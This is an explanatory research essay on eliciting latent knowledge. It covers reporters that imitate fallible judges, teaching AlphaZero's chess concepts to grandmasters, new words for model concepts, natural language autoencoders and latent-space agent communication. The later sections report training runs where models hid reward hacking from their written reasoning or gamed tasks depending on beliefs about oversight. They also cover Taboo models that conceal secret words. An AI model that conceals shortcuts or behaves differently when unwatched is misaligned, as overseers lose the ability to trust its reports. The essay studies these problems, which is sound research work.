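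In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which had published the problem, offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to the main types. One proposal was that training could penalise abrupt changes in the answers. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the untouched room. The thief is faster on each attempt, and on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, whereas the simulator reports the first nine thefts and then suddenly says that the diamond is safe. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence changes the predictor only slightly but greatly changes the world it describes, so the translator's answers would also change abruptly.

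Another proposal is to train the reporter on a series of increasingly careful judges, in the hope that it will learn the truth. ARC objected that the reporter might instead learn to imitate a judge slightly better than any in the series, who could still miss some tampering. Labelling each answer with the judge who gave it could prevent this, because the reporter would have to reproduce each judge's mistakes. But ARC expected such a reporter to learn how the labelled answers were produced, and to behave badly when asked to answer as a judge too good to have produced any of them.

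*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reports a small-scale test of a similar idea. The model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Simulated judges gave credit for agreeing with the user, and each prompt described how suggestible the judge was. When the prompt described a stricter judge than any in training, the trained model agreed with 21.6 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 per cent for a model trained without the descriptions, although three of the nine runs failed. The test was easier than ARC's problem because some of the training judges already gave more credit for correcting a wrong answer than for accepting it, whereas in the SmartVault there may be tampering that no judge can detect.

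By 2026 researchers had made more progress on extracting knowledge from models than on guaranteeing that a reporter is truthful. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work on "quirky" models, where simple classifiers recovered correct answers from a model's internal activity even when its output was wrong. *MechELK* (2026) reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3 per cent of cases where the output was wrong or evasive. Researchers can score these tests only if they know the right answer, so the tests cannot show whether the methods would work on a distinction that nobody has yet drawn.

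The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped to solve the problem by detecting answers that look good for unusual internal reasons. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that nobody has turned this hope into a precise mathematical conjecture and that the work is mostly on hold. ARC now concentrates on predicting how models behave by analysing their computations. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned to lead the organisation, gives it about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. In 2026, Anthropic's alignment blog still listed eliciting latent knowledge among the tasks that are hard to supervise.

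### Predictions about trained reporters

The six-state example and the scale from 0 to 1 lead to testable predictions, which apply most strongly to reporters whose judges guess when unsure.

**Errors cluster near the boundaries of human categories.** Suppose a reading counts as "high" from 0.5, but the judge only recognises it as high from 0.6. Training on his verdicts moves the reporter's boundary to 0.6, so all its errors fall between 0.5 and 0.6. Errors caused by ignorance would cluster where the model was unsure of the reading. The thief's screen offers a sharper test, because a simulator's answer should change exactly where the camera no longer shows the theft.

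**Familiar words change meaning.** In the six-state example, "safe" should cover five states, but the imitator uses it for all six. In its answers, the word means "the judge would find nothing wrong". With many judges, the meaning should follow the typical judge's usage. If their boundaries for "high" are evenly spread between 0.5 and 0.7, and a random judge grades each answer, "high" earns more reward on average than "low" only for values above 0.6, where most judges accept it. A written guideline that puts the boundary at 0.5 has no effect unless it changes how the judges grade. Researchers could train copies of one model with different groups of judges and test whether the model's boundary moves with the group's.

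**Reports lose distinctions that the judge cannot see.** When the state is 1, 2 or 3, the truthful reporter's answer carries 0.92 bits of information about whether there is danger, and the imitator's carries none. Researchers could test this by comparing pairs of cases that look the same to the judge but actually differ. The trained reporter's answers should match within each pair, even when a classifier that reads the model's internal activity can tell the cases apart. If the judge abstains, training no longer discourages the distinction, so it may remain in the reports.

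**Better incentives alone do not restore missing words.** Doubling every mark doubles both reporters' scores and leaves the imitator ahead. Paying people to agree with each other has a similar limit. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) shows that such payments elicit what is common knowledge between them, and that schemes without verification can do essentially no better unless the information has some special structure. For two partitions, common knowledge is what remains after merging overlapping cells, as in the earlier calculation of redundancy. If one agent can distinguish all six states and the other can only tell low from high, their common knowledge is whether the state is low or high.

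Some schemes make truth-telling an equilibrium by assuming more about how people's information is related. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed over 25 schemes for eliciting information that nobody can verify and found limited and generally weak evidence of their effect on truth-telling. Larger rewards should leave reporters' errors in state 3 unchanged, while an instrument that lets the judge recognise state 3 should reduce them.

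### Whether human text already supplies the concepts

Language models learn from so much human writing that they may already share our concepts. If so, answering truthfully could be the simplest way to fit the judge's grades, and the model might not learn the judge's mistakes. As evidence, Harris and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues, in which strong models trained on weaker models' answers corrected some of the errors in those answers. The strong models did this more reliably if they had first received extra training on material related to the task.

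But random mistakes are much easier to correct than systematic ones. Suppose a judge can recognise every state but marks a random tenth of the answers wrongly. The truthful reporter scores 0.9, and no other reporter can do better, because the judge's mistakes are unpredictable. The judge who cannot recognise state 3 makes mistakes that follow a rule, and a reporter that learns the rule gains a sixth of the marks. Harris and colleagues give sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, as an example of a simple rule that training can reward in this way.

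Having human concepts does not make a reporter truthful, because the human simulator needs them too. In the SmartVault example, it uses the concepts "diamond" and "room" to predict what people will believe. Human writing also contains only distinctions that people have already drawn, while the harder cases involve distinctions that a model learns for itself. Christiano and colleagues thought in 2021 that language models might do most of their thinking in human concepts, but that at least some of it might be quite alien.

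The objection is strongest when the judge abstains, because the truthful reporter and the imitator then get equal grades, and a model that already has an ordinary concept of danger may well end up answering truthfully. When the judge guesses, the imitator gets higher grades, so the model has to be influenced more by the shared concept than by the grades to end up truthful.

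## Experiments on carrying AI concepts over to people

People can only ask a reporter about distinctions they have already drawn, so it matters whether models use other distinctions and whether people can learn them. Chess is a good place to test this because people have been naming chess ideas for centuries, while the program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games.

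### Looking for concepts that players lack

AlphaZero rediscovered many human chess concepts. Its neural network turns each input into lists of numbers called *activations*. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found strong correspondences between these activations and human chess concepts, none of which the network had before training.

Some chess models seem to move away from human concepts as they process a position. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards alien concepts. Another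 possible explanation is that these layers discard information that no longer affects the move, or store it in a form that the detectors miss. The lower accuracy also does not show what the network uses in place of human concepts.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) made a more direct search in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They first compared AlphaZero's activations for positions from its own games with its activations for positions from grandmasters' games. For each set they counted how many independent directions the activations cover, a rough proxy for the number of concepts. In one late layer the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones, and in the layer that chooses moves it was 6,771 and 6,544. The raw board positions gave almost equal counts (728 and 730), so the difference does not simply reflect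 more varied positions. The difference is small, though, and an extra direction need not be a concept that anyone could use.

To find individual concepts, Schut and colleagues compared the continuation that AlphaZero chooses when planning with the ones it considers and rejects. They searched for a list of numbers, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that matched AlphaZero's activations more closely all along the chosen continuation than along the rejected ones. Such a list represents a concept that the plan increases. They reversed the comparison to find concepts that a plan avoids. They concentrated on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since a concept that AlphaZero learned late is more likely to be new to people.

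Many candidates found this way are familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so two filters followed:

- **Teachability.** An early version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final version in less than a fifth of a concept's positions, trained on some of those positions and then took a test on others. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. For comparison, a second student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and improved much less.
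- **Novelty.** The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining concept from the main directions in AlphaZero's games and from those in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the smaller error. This removed another 27.1 per cent.

About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The later results therefore apply to concepts that a weaker copy of the same program could learn quickly from examples. Some of the rejected candidates were probably noise, but the filters would also have removed any real concepts that are hard to teach.

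### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach some of these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The players first solved puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

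| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, the natural move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the black king enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

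Across the 13 concepts, players improved on eight, stayed level on three and did worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. With a total gain of 11 puzzles, eight rises and two falls, the changes vary least if five concepts gained two puzzles, three gained one and two lost one. Even then the standard error is about 0.32, so the average gain is at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported figure. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more rises in ten changes would happen about 5 per cent of the time. This is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that the players improved.

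The human study is weaker evidence that the players learned these particular concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they might simply have looked harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for unobvious ideas. A comparison with students who learned from random positions would settle the matter. The test on the early version of AlphaZero included this control, but the human study had no equivalent. A follow-up could teach each player half of the concepts and test all of them. If players learn specific concepts, their scores should rise mainly on the ones they studied.

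The players also learned the concepts without seeing labels for them, and the researchers admit that it is not obvious what unites the puzzles for the bishop concept. Their best description is that it exploits the opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, which would fit much good chess. The players seem to have gained some of AlphaZero's ability to recognise when a plan works, but they did not gain a term they could use to ask AlphaZero a question.

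### New words for a model's concepts

People could name such concepts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose *neologisms*, new words for machine concepts that people need to learn or human concepts that machines need to learn. Existing words can mislead even when they nearly fit. OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded people that the unit's concept probably has different boundaries from human sentiment.

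A useful new word must be neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would almost never apply, and "thing" applies to nearly everything. This resembles Crémer and colleagues' rule that frequent problems should have narrow words, with the added requirement that the learner already be close to understanding the concept. That is why strong chess players were good subjects for the AlphaZero experiment.

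One objection is that we already have enough words, because people can describe a new concept by combining old ones. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a description may exist for any concept, but reply that it could be long and hard to combine with other words. Anyone who had to explain what a house is each time would struggle to talk about courthouses and houseboats. So the disagreement is mostly about how much effort descriptions take, not what language can express. Another objection is that machine concepts will converge on human ones as models improve. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap. AlphaZero gives this some support, but they assume that people and machines have different concepts, and most of their argument depends on that assumption.

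A later experiment tested whether a model can learn a new word and then explain it. Language models represent each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a word to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and trained only that word's embedding. They took 700 questions, added to each a request for the kind of answer the new word describes, and paired each with three sample answers of that kind. Training adjusted the embedding to make these answers more likely relative to the model's usual ones.

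The seven properties included brevity, flattery and being wrong. On 100 new questions, the researchers measured how far each new word moved the model from its normal behaviour towards that of the training examples. On average, the words closed 92 per cent of the gap. The word for long answers had the least effect, closing only 36 per cent.

They then asked the model what each word meant. It had never seen a definition, but it could offer synonyms and answer a twelve-item questionnaire. A larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the questionnaire answers into one description. To test a definition, the researchers put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured the behaviour again. They call this *plug-in evaluation*.

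| In the prompt | Average share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| The new word | 92% |
| The long description | 83% |
| The best synonym | 39% |
| The first synonym | 25% |

The long descriptions did well overall, but not in every case. The description of a word that made the model use "like" more often closed only 32 per cent of the gap, while the word itself closed 103 per cent.

Plug-in evaluation tests how a definition affects a model, which may differ from how a person would understand it. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65 per cent of the way to the target. Gemini-2.5-Flash's median answer also fell from 37 sentences to 4. The study calls "lack" a *machine-only synonym*, because two models could use it to convey brevity to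 each other but a person reading it would not know what they meant. Conversely, asking Gemma for a "detailed" answer made its answers slightly shorter, even though "detailed" sounds to a person like a good definition of the word for long answers.

A definition can also score well for the wrong reasons, because a single score cannot distinguish two concepts that raise it equally. The description of the word for wrong answers closed 127 per cent of the gap. It included instructions to give fragments, random words or strings of characters, which a judge would rate as wrong. But someone relying on the description would expect gibberish and might not recognise a fluent, plausible mistake.

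The larger limitation is that the new words named concepts people already have, such as flattery and brevity. One part of the experiment came closer to a machine concept, with a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time after learning the word, compared with 28 per cent when it was given five examples in the prompt. This shows that one model can learn a fairly obscure property of another, but not that a person could learn it from Gemma's explanation.

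### Putting internal states into sentences

Another approach translates the activations themselves. An older method, the sparse autoencoder, breaks an activation into a weighted mixture of learned directions, which researchers then label. They judge each label by how well it predicts when its direction will be active.

If the label is coarser than the direction, the result depends on which cases the test includes. Suppose a direction is active only in state 3 of six equally likely states, and its label is "low", meaning 1, 2 or 3. The label fits every active case, so a test on active cases alone finds no errors. But the label also predicts activity in states 1 and 2, so two-thirds of its predictions of activity are false. Anyone who relied on it would miss the distinction that mattered in the earlier example of a dangerous state.

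*Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, replace the learned dictionary with ordinary English. One model, the verbaliser, takes an activation in the place where a word's embedding would normally go and writes a short text. A second model, the reconstructor, reads only the text and tries to recover the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises as the average of

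1 − cos(reconstruction, original),

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), training was unstable when both models began as exact copies of the model under study. The developers therefore first trained them on activations paired with summaries that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had written of the preceding text.

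Reconstruction has a clear advantage over asking whether a description sounds right. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes that it can be used to assess how much of the original state the text retains. But a good score doesn't rule out two serious failures.

The text can leave out a small but important component. Suppose an activation has a component of 0.995 that records the topic and another of either +0.1 or −0.1 that records whether something is dangerous. If the text mentions only the topic, the reconstructor can return the topic direction and score a cosine of 0.995. During training, also stating whether the thing is dangerous can raise the cosine by at most 0.005, even though leaving this out deprives the reader of a full bit of information.

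The text can also mean one thing to the reconstructor and another to a human reader. Like the sexton and Revere, the verbaliser and reconstructor can succeed with any convention they share. If the verbaliser wrote "safe" for danger and the reconstructor read it that way, the reconstruction would be perfect. Starting from Claude's summaries makes ordinary English the natural convention, but the pair could drift away from it without lowering the reconstruction score.

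Other checks can catch some of these failures. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* uses a different method, which ranks candidate concepts by how well they match an activation, and checks it by swapping in another activation while keeping the candidates fixed. If the ranking stays the same, it depends on the candidates and not on the model's state. A similar swap would expose a verbaliser that writes plausible text regardless of its input. Neither swap would reveal a concept boundary in the wrong place. To detect that, researchers need to test cases on both sides of the boundary.

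The best check on a method that puts activations into words is whether it recovers a fact that the researchers know and the model does not reveal. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used "Taboo" models, which had been trained not to reveal a secret word. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from the Taboo model's and put the difference into words. For most of the models, the resulting text contained the secret word. Further training on such differences improved the results on Taboo models not used in that training.

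The same study combined activations to form analogies like "king minus man plus woman". The descriptions usually named the result, here "queen", but rarely mentioned the subtracted word. This may be partly correct, since the combination may resemble the activation for "queen". But someone who wants to know what changed inside a model needs to know what disappeared as well as what appeared. At detecting broad misbehaviour that develops after narrow training, the method beat a baseline that used only the model's behaviour, but did not beat the best existing methods for comparing models.

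All these successes involve existing English words. An NLA is less limited than a single label because it can describe an unfamiliar concept in a sentence or two. But its score would not measure whether a reader could use that description to sort new cases, as the grandmasters had to with new puzzles.

### Models that communicate without words

Models can avoid the loss by exchanging activations instead of words. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one language model wrote a plan for a task and passed on its last-layer activations instead of the text. A small trained adapter converted these for a second model, which carried out the task. The paper cites an estimate that one such activation can hold about 40,000 bits, while a text token (a word or part of one) holds about 15.

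The method was tested on ALFWorld, a set of text-based simulations of household tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with Qwen2.5-7B as the receiver, averaged over three runs.

| What the receiver got | Familiar kinds of task | Unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 70.5 | 65.4 |
| The same plan as text | 64.3 | 62.4 |
| Nothing | 62.1 | 62.2 |
| Activations from a different task | 61.4 | 61.9 |
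| Text, with the receiver trained fully on written plans | 67.1 | 64.9 |

The fourth row is a control. Activations from the wrong task did not help, so the receiver was using their content and not just benefiting from extra input. In the last row, which is the fairest comparison with words, the advantage of activations falls to about three points on familiar tasks and half a point on unfamiliar ones. On a set of mathematics problems, the receiver trained on written plans did better overall, with 38.4 per cent correct against 36.9, although activations were slightly ahead on the hardest problems.

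A channel with thousands of times the capacity therefore improved results by a few points at most. As with the dangerous state, the extra bits matter only if they change a decision. The results also do not show that the activations carried concepts people have no words for. Du and colleagues suggest that text discards alternative lines of reasoning, but a longer message could have spelled those out. Their training also rewarded the receiver for acting much as it would have on the written plan, which discouraged it from using anything very different from what the words conveyed.

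People cannot read the messages when models communicate by passing activations. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this kind of work, lists efficiency and fidelity among the advantages, but notes that single numbers in an activation usually have no simple meaning for people. Passing activations worked even across model families, with a Llama receiver completing about 71 per cent of the household tasks using activations from Qwen. An adapter can learn to map one model's activations to another's from thousands of examples, but people would need something like an NLA to follow the conversation, with the losses that involves.

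### A missing concept or a concealed one

A model may leave something out because people lack the concept for it, or because training rewarded silence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a clear case of the second. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which penalties for taking shortcuts affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

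If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26 per cent, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number left unmentioned would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The penalty would then have left most of the old admissions in place, and nearly all the added shortcuts would have gone unmentioned.

A shortage of words cannot explain this, because the model mentioned almost nine in ten shortcuts at the start. In a similar Google run without visible reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The likely cause is the change in incentive, since the vocabulary stayed the same.

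Incentives can also distort reasoning less directly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports training runs with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's outputs. The model learned to take shortcuts while its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. This may be because honest-sounding reasoning was closer to what the original model would have written, and so drew a smaller penalty.

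A third explanation for a model's silence is that it never learned to volunteer the information, even though a word for it exists and using that word carries no penalty. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether NLAs can bring out facts that help a model predict text but that it has probably never learned to volunteer, such as the age group of a blog's author or the period of a book. The researchers also ask the model directly, in 32 phrasings, so that a failure caused by one badly worded question isn't mistaken for ignorance. People already have words for age and historical period, so if an NLA reveals the answer and direct questions do not, the obstacle is how the model reports rather than the concepts themselves.

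To tell these explanations apart, researchers first need evidence that the model represents the distinction, for example from a classifier that reads its activations. They can then change the incentives and the vocabulary separately.

| Why the model leaves it out | Remove the incentive, keep the words | Teach a word for it, keep the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| No shared word or concept | Still missing | Appears |
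| Concealment | Appears | Still missing |
| Both | Still missing | Still missing |

In the last case, the distinction should appear only when researchers make both changes. If it does not appear even then, the model may never have learned to report it.

*why models task game* shows one way to change the incentives without retraining. It varied what DeepSeek v4 Pro believed about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success, and each belief affected whether the model gamed its task. The same changes could reveal whether a model's reports depend on who it thinks is reading. But a habit formed under a penalty may persist after the penalty is gone, so a model that stays silent when it believes nobody is checking may still have the words. Google's comparison avoids that problem because the incentives differed during training.

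Teaching a model a new word can also give misleading results. If a grader penalises the word "shortcut", the model might admit to shortcuts under a new name only because the grader does not recognise that name. The model would then start reporting shortcuts after learning the word, and its earlier concealment would look like a gap in vocabulary. To avoid this, experimenters have to teach the grader the new word too, and have it treat both words the same way.

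The Taboo models are useful for testing concealment because the answer is known, but the answer is always an ordinary word. Chess could supply concepts that have no agreed human name. Those that passed Schut and colleagues' filters are examples, and AlphaZero's plans show where each one applies. Researchers could train a model that has such a concept to comment on positions, with one group of graders marking down unfamiliar explanations and another marking only whether the comments predict AlphaZero's moves. They could then teach the concept to half of each group and see whether teaching the graders or changing what they mark brings the concept into the comments.
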